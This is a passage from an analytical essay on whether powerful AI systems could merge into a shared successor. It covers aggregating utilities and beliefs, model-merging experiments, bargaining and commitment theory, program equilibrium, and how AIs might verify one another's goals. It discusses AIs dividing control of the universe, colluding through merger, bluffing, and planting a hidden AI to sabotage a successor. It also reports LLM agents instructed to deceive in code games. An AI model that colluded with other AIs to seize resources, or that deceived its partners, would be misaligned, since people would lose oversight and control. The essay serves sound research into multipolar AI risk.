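Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of its share of the universe, so early gains matter more than later ones. Equal weights then give each AI half the universe, and a weight of 0.6 gives an AI about 69% of it. But if utility equals the share itself, an AI with a weight of 0.6 gets everything. Machine-learning researchers draw the same distinction when training systems on competing objectives. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) explains that mixtures of the two extreme policies cover all of a straight frontier, but a curved frontier requires policies that compromise between the objectives.

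The paperclip makers in the usual stories value each additional paperclip as much as the last, so they are the kind of agents most likely to need a lottery. Agents with many different wants probably face a more curved frontier, where fixed weights are enough. As a third option for a straight frontier, Critch suggests altering the parties' utility functions very slightly to make it curve. All-or-nothing goals complicate the deal but don't rule it out.

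### When the parties believe different things

In Dai's other example, the AIs' goals don't conflict. Two AIs find an alien artefact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started with different assumptions about the world.

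If they stay separate, each AI tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the 2 it gives up. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, that agent gives each guess a probability of 0.45. Each try is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the agent tries neither. Each AI would get 2 from merging instead of the 2.7 it expects on its own, so both refuse.

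Two AIs that differ in both beliefs and goals generally can't build a standard rational successor that always does what they both prefer, however they average their beliefs and goals. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, studied groups in which every member, and the group itself, has one set of beliefs and one utility function and maximises expected utility. He also required the group to respect unanimous preferences. Under weak versions of that requirement, and some technical restrictions, the only solutions are dictatorial, meaning that the group follows one member. Under a stronger version there is no solution. Without those restrictions, special relationships between the members' beliefs or utilities can allow other solutions.

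Agents with different beliefs can still build a successor of a less standard kind. Critch considers two players, who might be states, companies or individuals, designing a machine to act for both. Each player has its own utility function and beliefs, and knows what the other believes. Critch proves that if a policy for the machine is Pareto optimal, with each player judging by its own beliefs, the policy must use each player's beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that player. As the machine makes observations, the policy must also multiply the weight it gives each player by the probability that player assigned to those observations.

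Using each player's own beliefs is enough to open the safe. The successor values A's guess at 2.7 for A and B's guess at 2.7 for B. With any weights that add up to 1, trying both guesses is worth 2.7 and trying neither is worth 2, so the successor tries both, as the AIs would have done separately.

The changing weights work like a bet. Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, and A gives some event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. If the event happens, each weight is multiplied by the probability that agent gave it, which yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B. Scaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so A's weight falls to 0.125 and B's rises to 0.875.

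Both players like this arrangement in advance because each expects the other to be wrong, and so expects to finish with more than the half it started with. A expects its weight after the event to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. B expects the same average for its own weight.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Cutting the cake in half gives each only 20. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot give both an expected utility of 27. If the weight on Alice's utility is below one third,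 the robot gives the whole cake to Bob, and if the weight is above two thirds, it gives the whole cake to Alice. Between those weights, it cuts the cake in half. At exactly one third or two thirds, one of them still expects less than 27.

The proof uses an imaginary world in which somebody tosses a hidden coin at the start, with odds set by the weights of players A and B. The world then works as the winner of the toss believes, and only the winner's goals matter. A machine that maximised expected utility in this world would treat each observation as evidence about the coin, and so would gradually favour the goals of whichever player predicted better. Critch shows that the Pareto optimal policies for the real world are exactly those that are best in the imaginary world for some choice of odds. When the players hold the same beliefs, observations give no evidence about the coin, so the weights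 stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula as a special case.

This also explains why the result is consistent with Mongin's, which showed that a group can't combine ordinary rationality with respect for unanimity. Critch's machine respects every unanimous preference about its overall policy but gives up part of ordinary rationality. What it values depends on whose beliefs about the world turn out to be right, so it doesn't have one set of beliefs and a separate, fixed set of goals.

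Some economists would instead weaken the Pareto condition so that a group need not act on what economists call spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob's bet is an example, since they agree to it only because they hold opposite beliefs, and at least one of them is badly wrong. Weakening the condition may be good advice for a government deciding for its citizens, but it doesn't help with a voluntary merger, because each AI will judge the contract by its own beliefs.

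Critch's solution requires the parties to know one another's beliefs and to have already learned what they can from them. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she may do better to give up some weight in return for that information than to bet against him. Players might also misstate their beliefs or exaggerate their outside options to win a larger weight. Critch leaves both problems open. Still, the theorem shows that two AIs that disagree about the world can, in principle, merge without first settling the disagreement, by writing it into the contract as a bet.

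In 2019 Dai thought the issue might be set aside. He argued that if AIs merge at all, they will adopt ways of making decisions that survive a merger. He suspected that updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw any evidence, might already be one. This was a conjecture he had not spent much time on.

### Whether a neural network contains a goal to combine

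All these results start from two known utility functions. In 2019, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, objected to Dai that a neural network's goals may be hard to write down. Dai proposed isolating the parts of each network that score outcomes and averaging the scores.

Dai's reply assumes that such parts exist, which Ngo has since given reasons to doubt. An agent that learns represents its beliefs and goals using the same concepts, so when the concepts change, both change. Agents also pick up many habits by trial and error, without a clear idea of how those habits serve a goal. For example, a trading AI that has learned to avoid rarely traded shares might dislike risk, or it might have noticed that such trades lose money, and its network need not contain a record of which. Someone extracting its utility function would have to choose between these explanations, and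 the successor would behave differently depending on the choice.

Dai's fallback argument is that AIs with separable goals would merge and outcompete the others, but this works only if the merging AIs are nearly as intelligent as their competitors. Responding to a later version of the argument, Ngo at first thought that AIs with explicit utility functions probably wouldn't be competitive, just as AI built from hand-written symbols and rules couldn't compete with deep learning. On reflection he gave the argument more credit, because companies come fairly close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value, and this helps them raise money and acquire one another. He concluded that an agent's readiness to merge depends more on whether others can read its goals than on whether it is a perfect maximiser.

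Ngo's preferred alternative is for agents to agree on how to make decisions, such as by voting or by giving each agent its own area of responsibility. They could do this without extracting a utility function or foreseeing every situation the group might face. But an agent that keeps a vote keeps some power to refuse, so this arrangement is closer to a treaty than to a merger into a successor.

The separability objection shows that two neural networks may be unable to state an acceptable compromise accurately, even if one exists, which makes agreeing to it riskier. An AI that extracted its own goal wrongly would hand all its resources to a successor that pursued the wrong goal, even if both sides could check that the agreed goal had been installed. A cautious AI might therefore wait until it understood itself better. Dai feared instead that the advantages of joining a powerful coalition would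 push agents to simplify their goals before they understood them.

### Experiments on merging trained models

The closest real analogue is model merging, in which engineers combine the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of neural networks trained for different purposes. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training a new agent on both goals, using a simulated running robot called MO-Cheetah. Two artificial teachers judged the robot on the same two components of its performance. One weighted them 0.6 and 0.4, and the other reversed the weights, so the teachers disagreed only mildly.

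Adikari and colleagues trained two controllers from the same initial network, one to please each teacher, and then blended their parameters. An equal blend scored about 820 by the first teacher's standard and 498 by the second's. Blends that took 80% of their parameters from either controller scored roughly three times as well by both standards. The equal blend ran so badly that neither teacher would have accepted it. The team suggests that averaging works only when the two networks have stayed in a connected region of the space of possible parameters, as models fine-tuned from a common ancestor may do.

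Their main method does much better. For each teacher, it trains a reward model, a network that predicts how that teacher would score the robot's behaviour. It then trains new controllers on weighted sums of the predictions. The best compromise scored 4,886 on a measure that puts two thirds of its weight on the worse-off teacher. The equal blend's average scores would give about 600 on the same measure, though the comparison is rough because 4,886 is the best result from several controllers. When the team set the teachers' weights as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1, the new controllers still achieved more than 90% of the performance of controllers trained on the teachers' true scores.

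This method closely resembles Dai's proposal to average the scores and build a new agent to maximise the result. It supports the idea that a successor can serve two scoring systems well once somebody has both. It doesn't answer Ngo's objection, because the researchers trained the reward models as separate networks from the beginning and never had to find and extract a goal from a finished controller.

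Blending works better among language models that share a base model. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model to balance helpfulness against harmlessness at six weights. They then blended neighbouring versions to reach weights in between, and compared each blend with a model trained directly at that weight. On average, the blends came closer to the directly trained models than the nearest existing versions did. In five of ten comparisons, there was no detectable difference between the blend and the directly trained model. But at a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the blend fell well short. This was also an easy case, because each blended pair shared a base model and had been trained at neighbouring weights on the same two goals. Each model came from a single training run, and other AI models did all the scoring.

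Theory gives a reason to expect such shortfalls. Rewarded soups and similar methods, which blend models trained on different rewards, assume that the blends give the best available trade-offs between those rewards. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that this assumption fails for almost all the standard ways of keeping a fine-tuned model close to its starting point. Two AIs would therefore do better to insist on a new agent trained on both sets of rewards than to accept a successor made by averaging their networks.

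Tsoi and Dönmez also tested whether they could predict that two goals would conflict. In a set of answers rated by people, ratings for helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only about 3% of pairs, and a single model could improve on both however the two goals were weighted. Ratings for helpfulness and brevity favoured different answers in 77% of pairs, and training produced a clear trade-off between them. The prediction failed on a second set of answers, rated by GPT-4, where the goals looked compatible but every trained model got worse on one of them. Much of the apparent conflict came from models producing long, repetitive text, and both scores rose when the researchers suppressed the repetition. Two AIs negotiating a merger could similarly mistake a fixable flaw for a conflict between their goals and overestimate how much each has to give up.

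None of these experiments includes a party that can refuse the combined goals. The researchers choose the goals and the weights, and the models have no resources of their own and no outside option. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025), for example, assumes the weight on each objective is known before training starts. Two principals would first have to agree on those weights, and each would compare the merger with what it could get by staying separate.

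## When merging beats continued trade

The sceptics' strongest general point is that an agent that stays separate may already get most of what a merger could offer. Rivals can avoid a war by signing a treaty, and they can put resources to better use by trading them. Merging makes sense only if it offers gains that treaties and trade don't, and if those gains justify the risk of handing everything over.

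### How much separate agents can achieve

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when both sides know beforehand that war always brings losses. He imagined two parties dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. Otherwise either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

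More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability q, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB, measured as fractions of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between q − cA and q + cB. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists whenever war is costly, even if the two sides have very different goals, provided that they agree on the odds, can divide the prize finely enough, and don't prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average outcome.

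When two sides care about different parts of a prize, a deal can give both more than they would get by dividing it according to their strength. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each has an even chance of winning and scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, for an expected score of 50. The ecologists care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least. If both sides score this arrangement at 60, each gains 10 points without changing its goals.

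Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* in 2025. The essay lists other differences that make trade worthwhile. Agents may want different natural resources or places, or differ in patience or attitude to risk. For example, if most people want a fairly familiar kind of utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each group would then get nearly the best future it could imagine.

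The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people would make private deals until no mutually beneficial ones remained. A reader of Dai's 2019 post pointed out that this outcome is equivalent to what Dai wanted from a merger. Suppose A wants paperclips and owns a plant that can make either 4 paperclips or 10 staples an hour. B wants staples and owns a plant that can make either 10 paperclips or 4 staples an hour. Each gets 4 of what it wants per hour from its own plant, but 10 if they swap. A successor that gave equal weight to paperclips and staples would run the plants the same way A and B do after the swap.

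More generally, if no other result would make one trader better off without making the other worse off, then the traders' result maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. This may require allowing lotteries between outcomes, so that the set of achievable utilities is convex. Perfect trade therefore already maximises a compromise utility function, although neither trader has adopted it as a goal. A merger can only recover the resources that trading uses up and the gains that it misses.

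Those costs may fall sharply. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to bargain on people's behalf at almost no cost. A delivery truck's agent might see a high price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and immediately work out whether to pay the residents or take another route. Krier suggests that legal work costing $10,000 today might cost pennies. Companies often merge because dealing with each other is expensive. If Krier is right, this reason to merge would be weaker for AIs than for companies, even if merging also became easier.

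### Where bargaining breaks down

Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational states still fight. One is that each side has private information about its strength or determination, and can get a better deal by misrepresenting it. Talking therefore may not correct their conflicting estimates of who would win. Before their war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia that its forces were strong. Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan would have hurt its chances of winning by revealing its plans.

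In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such failures to be especially likely between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two may analyse information very differently. Two AIs with different designs could have similar trouble. Parties that merge still face this problem, because they must first agree on weights and each has a reason to bluff. But they face it only once, whereas separate agents may face it in every new dispute.

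Fearon's other explanation is that the parties can't commit to keeping a deal. In Dai's example of rolling a die instead of fighting, A could still attack after losing the roll, so its total chance of taking over B would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Paying B to surrender fails for a similar reason. A could compensate B for giving up its one-in-ten chance of avoiding takeover, but A could take the payment back once it was in charge.

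Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems. Rivals who can't divide a throne or a planet can still divide the chance of getting it, for example by rolling a die, if something holds both of them to the result.

Commitment problems get worse when striking first brings an advantage. Suppose that in the $100 example, whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.75. A surprise attack is then worth 0.75 × $100 − $20 = $55. Each side needs at least $55 to keep the peace, but they have only $100 to share. Both would still prefer a $50–$50 split to a war in which neither has the advantage of surprise, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

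Shifts in power can have the same effect. Suppose the prize is $100 a year for five years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. B has an even chance of winning now but only a 10% chance from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 500 − 20 = $230 to B. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most $100 in the first year. After that, war would be worth only 0.1 × 400 − 20 = $20 to B, so A has no reason to give it much more than that over the remaining four years. B can expect only about $120 from peace, so it attacks, even though a lasting even split would have been worth $250 to each side. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack.

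A successor built before the shift could guarantee B's share, because no separate A would remain to reopen the bargain. A treaty could also guarantee it, but only if somebody enforced it. Krier accepts that his system needs a state with courts, since a truck company might refuse to pay what its agent promised. Binding the state itself is harder. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu argues that those who hold political power can't bind their own future actions, because no outside agency can force them to keep a bargain. A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports the general idea that commitment matters. Players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when doing so meant redistributing power.

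The most powerful AIs would be in the position of Acemoglu's rulers. Two of them could build a referee to police them, but a referee strong enough to restrain both could also rob both. They would have to inspect it about as carefully as they would inspect a merged successor, so better verification helps treaties as well as mergers. A weaker referee might be enough if it only had to detect cheating, or if the two AIs were closely matched and each could punish the other.

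Threats can spoil trade even when contracts are reliable. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives them to her, Bob will probably think the outcome is worse than if Alice had never been involved. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. A completed merger would end such threats between the parties, but outsiders could still make them, and so could the parties while negotiating the merger.

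### Gains that ordinary trade misses

Tomasik's two movements do well because each can satisfy its most important wishes first. Agents that value every additional unit as much as the last have less to gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both value worship but follow different gods. Their values look similar, but no act of worship serves both gods, so they have little to trade.

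Forethought's follow-up essay, *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), puts a limit on the gains. If two such agents each control a galaxy, the best possible trade roughly doubles what each gets, and only if they can find something nearly perfect for both. Paperclips and staples don't seem to allow this. Merging wouldn't help, because a merged successor would have the same materials to work with. It would mainly benefit a paperclip maker and a staple maker by letting them avoid conflict and stop guarding against each other.

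Some agents wouldn't accept a fair split. Tomasik describes one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting everything would give it half in expectation. It would prefer the gamble, so a compromise with it would require a lottery for control instead of a division of territory.

Shared goods offer much larger gains. *Moral public goods* describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of simulations a thousand times as much, so when they decide separately, they all choose simulations. If they all switched, each would benefit from a million galaxies instead of one, with each galaxy worth a thousandth as much to them, and so would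 be a thousand times better off.

But each person would do better if everyone else switched and they didn't. Forethought found this problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts. If a contract needs every signature, it fails when one person refuses, but if it needs only 90% of them, people are tempted to leave the signing to others. An agent might also rewrite itself to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask it to contribute.

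A successor would avoid this problem because it would decide how to use all the galaxies. Forethought recommends a government that can tax people to pay for what they jointly value, which is closer to an enforced treaty than to a merger. The gains shrink when there are fewer agents. A dozen equally rich AIs would benefit from all switching to the shared good only if each valued it more than a twelfth as much as its private one.

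Distance could favour merging too. Tomasik considers a civilisation spread across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years wide. Sending representatives to a central congress and getting decisions back could take 110 million years. The factions could send inspectors to distant galaxies, but the locals might destroy the inspectors, and it would be difficult to prove that they had.

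Tomasik suggests that such matters are easiest to settle before the first colonising probes leave. The factions could divide up the territory in advance, or agree on a compromise "payload" and send it everywhere, so that no faction could cheat by colonising more than its share. A payload that pursues an agreed compromise amounts to a successor. Tomasik also doubts that complex, learning minds could keep the same goals for billions of years. If they couldn't, copies of the successor in different galaxies might become rivals.

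### A threshold for merging

These considerations can be combined into a rule for a single agent. We score outcomes from the agent's own point of view, with 100 for controlling everything and 0 for losing everything. Then let

- M be the value of a genuine merger, in which the successor really pursues the agreed compromise;
- L be the value of what the agent has left if the others cheat;
- T be its outside option, whether that is trade, a treaty or war;
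- D be the loss it attaches to ceasing to be a distinct agent;
- p be the probability that the merger is genuine.

An agent that merges expects pM + (1 − p)L − D. It pays D whether or not the others cheat, because it has given up its separate existence in either case. It should merge if this total is at least T. Rearranging gives

p ≥ (T − L + D)/(M − L)

| Situation | T | M | L | D | Lowest acceptable p |
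|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging adds a little | 50 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Merging adds a lot | 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Merging adds a little, and the agent slightly prefers to stay distinct | 50 | 55 | 0 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Merging adds a little, and the agent strongly prefers to stay distinct | 50 | 55 | 0 | 6 | None |
| Merging adds a little, but a cheated agent keeps something | 50 | 55 | 30 | 0 | 0.80 |

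In the fourth case, the formula gives a probability above 1, so no amount of evidence would persuade the agent to merge. This happens whenever D is larger than M − T. The last case shows why two AIs might hand over their resources in stages, as in *AI 2027*. An agent that can still defend part of what it owns when it discovers cheating can accept a less certain deal.

The sceptics' point about trade affects T, so comparing a merger only with war makes the merger look much better than it is. Suppose Tomasik's two movements could get 60 each from a merger. If the only alternative is a fight, T is 50 and p must be at least 50/60, or about 0.83. But if a treaty would give each of them 58, T rises to 58 and p must be at least 58/60, or about 0.97.

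A merger must pass the test for every party, using that party's own values and its own estimate of p. Suppose A and B each have an outside option of 50, would be left with nothing if cheated, and don't mind ceasing to be distinct. A merger would produce 110 points of value, which they could divide in any way by bargaining over the successor. If each is 90% sure that the merger is genuine, each needs M to be at least 50/0.9, or 55.6. Together they would need 111.2 points, so no division of the 110 would satisfy both. If each is 95% sure, each needs only 52.6, which leaves nearly 5 points to bargain over.

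Larger mergers are harder to trust. Suppose an agent is considering ten partners, each with an independent 99% chance of being honest, and a single cheat could ruin everything. The chance that all ten are honest is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, just short of the 0.91 in the table's first case. A larger merger might still be worthwhile if it raised M enough, or if the partners could limit the damage one cheat could do.

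Each of the four questions that organise the rest of the argument bears mainly on one term. How well agents can verify one another's goals determines p. How fast leaders pull ahead changes T, raising it for the leader and lowering it for those left behind. If cognition rewards size, M exceeds what separate agents could achieve by trading. D depends on whether agents value remaining distinct. None of the four questions covers L, which depends on how the parties arrange the handover and on what a cheat would do to its victims.

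### What the rule leaves out

The rule takes the terms of the merger as given, so it doesn't explain how the parties choose the weights. They may fail to agree even when many possible deals would pass everyone's test. For example, two parties might each publicly commit to accepting no less than 60% of the gains, then find that the other has done the same.

Passing the test doesn't make a merger fair either. Suppose A makes a threat that lowers B's outside option from 50 to 30. If M is 55, and L and D are 0, the lowest p that B should accept falls from 0.91 to about 0.55. B may now sensibly agree to a merger it would have rejected before, because A has made refusal worse, so we couldn't conclude from B's consent that merging was better than peaceful trade.

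The five terms also affect one another. A partner that could seize everything by cheating has more reason to cheat when the prize is larger, so p may fall as M rises. A merger can also fall between genuine and fraudulent. The successor might follow the compromise for a century and then drift, or it might slightly favour whoever wrote more of its code. A fuller calculation would give each of these outcomes its own probability and value.

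Timing matters most for agents that can wait, because they can trade for another year and still merge later, whereas a merger may be impossible to undo. Suppose T is 50, M is 55, and L and D are 0. An agent that is 92% sure of its partners passes the test, since merging is worth 0.92 × 55 = 50.6, more than the 50 from trade. But if it expects better inspection tools to make it 99% sure by next year, waiting could be worth almost 0.99 × 55 = 54.5, minus whatever it loses through the delay. Its outside option then includes that later merger, so it should wait unless its position is likely to weaken in the meantime.

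## Whether AI agents can verify one another's goals

An agent that considers a merger has to estimate p, the probability that the successor will really pursue the agreed compromise. In several of the examples above, p had to exceed 90%. Whether an AI could ever be that sure depends on what it is trying to check. Suppose A is thinking of merging with B. A might want to know

1. what code B is running;
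2. what that code will do in one particular dealing;
3. what goal B pursues in general;
4. whether a successor that they build together has the goal they agreed on.

Answering one of these questions may not help much with the others. A could have a perfect copy of B's neural network and still not know what B wants. A could be certain that B will honour one contract without knowing what B would do if it controlled everything. A mostly needs evidence about B's conduct to make a treaty with it, but needs evidence about B's goals to merge with it. The theory of how programs can trust each other is almost entirely about conduct.

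### Programs that read each other

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

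*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by letting each player submit a computer program that makes the choice. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Suppose A and B both submit it. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch. The same is true for A. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player gains by switching alone.

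Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so there is an equilibrium in which B always cooperates and A defects half the time, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. Visible code can therefore make unfair agreements enforceable as well as fair ones. It may also start a race, because an AI that can prove its code to others has a reason to rewrite itself to accept only deals that strongly favor it, and to show the new code before anyone else does the same.

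Programs can also run the lotteries that AIs with all-or-nothing goals might need. A and B could each submit the same program with a number from 0 to 9 attached. The programs add the two numbers and keep the last digit. A digit from 0 to 5 means paperclips, and one from 6 to 9 means staples. If A picks its number at random, every last digit is equally likely whatever B picks, so B can't shift the 60–40 odds.

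*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that requiring an exact match of code would make two programs with the same rule defect against each other if their programmers had encoded it differently. Looking for a friendly phrase in the other program's code is also unreliable, because a cheat could put the phrase in a part of the program that never runs. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), the host recalls a tournament in which many entrants looked for a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you".

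A program could instead run its opponent's code, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a simple program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs that rely on simulation can't reach every bargain in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

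### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues used mathematical proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots seem to be stuck in a circle, since each will cooperate only after proving that the other will. In fact they cooperate:

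1. From the two programs' code, one can prove that *if* a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will cooperate, because each will find the proof and act on it.
2. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whenever a standard proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
3. A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

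The two programs don't have to match, and they can even be written in different languages. FairBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate no matter what, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits unconditional cooperators. An AI that cooperates unconditionally might therefore do better to keep its code private.

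Real computers can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that check every possible proof up to a fixed number of characters and then stop. One of them defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. When the researchers described the program to around 100 computer science students and faculty, about 95% guessed that the copies would run out of proofs and defect. Another program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of that program defect, because a prediction of defection can fulfil itself in the same way.

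Searching for a proof by checking every string in alphabetical order takes impractically long, but if somebody supplies the right proof at the start, both programs can check it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues also note that a program that requires proof of cooperation rewards opponents for being easy to understand, because it defects against even cooperative opponents if their code is too tangled to analyse. A population with many such programs would put pressure on all its members to be easy to analyse.

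### Language models that play with visible code

Until recently, most work on these games was theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can read and write programs for them. They took 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They removed comments and informative class names so the models had to follow the logic. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

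They then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs and play ten matches in a row, and repeated each pairing ten times. Before each new match, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that, as agents came to rely on the record of play.

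Visible code made cooperation possible in these experiments but did not guarantee it. Which types spread through a simulated population depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a harder game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, pure score-maximisers displaced both.

Newer models would surely read such programs more accurately, but the more important limitation is that the agents saw only short programs written by one another's neural networks, not the networks themselves. The experiment also guaranteed that those programs controlled the moves. Real agents could copy this arrangement by handing a narrow decision, such as releasing a payment, to a program simple enough for both sides to analyse. That would be useful for trade and treaties, but a merger needs a successor that can run a civilisation,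 and nobody knows how to write one that a partner could easily read and understand.

### Building a new agent together

All of these results assume that the program an agent shows is the one it runs. If A sends B a program, B can't tell whether A runs it. Tim Freeman proposed that A and B together build a new machine to run that program, with B watching the construction. A would then transfer all its resources to the machine and shut down. Dai noticed that B could do the same, which would make the new machine a successor to both. He called this process secure joint construction, and it is how he claimed AIs could merge.

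In Dai's simple model, each player sends the text of a program to a trusted service, which builds one machine for each distinct text. A player may then hand its resources to its machine, which makes all the player's later moves. In equilibrium, everyone sends the same text and hands over everything. The program cooperates if all the players have done so and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who holds back gets at most 1 instead of 3. The model leaves out how the machine would find out that a player had held back resources, which is hard if they are computers in an unknown location.

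Dai gives fairly strong reasons for thinking that a new agent is easier to check than an old one. B has to take A's account of A's past on trust, but it can watch the successor's whole history. The parties can also choose a design for the successor that is easy to inspect, even if neither of them was built that way.

The advantage shrinks if the only known way to make a capable AI is to train a huge neural network. A and B could then inspect every step of the successor's training and still not know what goal it had learned. Watching the construction would also not show them what either had done beforehand. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, warns that an agent could change its surroundings before making itself transparent, for instance by leaving behind a second AI with instructions to interfere with the successor ten years later.

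### Agents with something to hide

Showing its code can be dangerous even for an honest agent. If an agent would give in to a large enough threat, a rival who reads its code learns exactly how large. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models this problem as a territorial dispute between two countries. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a stingy offer, and a strong country 2 rejects it and fights. Country 2 could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn where its one weak point is.

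Suppose country 2's weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. Country 1 gains 10 from a sneak attack on the weak point and loses 15 if it attacks the wrong place. Without inspection, an attack is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5 on average, so country 1 doesn't attack. After inspection, country 1 knows where the weak point is, and an attack is worth 10. A strong country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out and accept the war.

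DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that reveals private information only if the other side's device is committed to the agreed settlement. Otherwise, the device withholds the information and carries out a punishment. Country 2 can then let country 1 learn how strong it is, because country 1 has already bound itself not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable result that gives each side at least what it could expect while being punished. These results include every efficient one, some of which cannot be achieved when the parties can only make claims about themselves.

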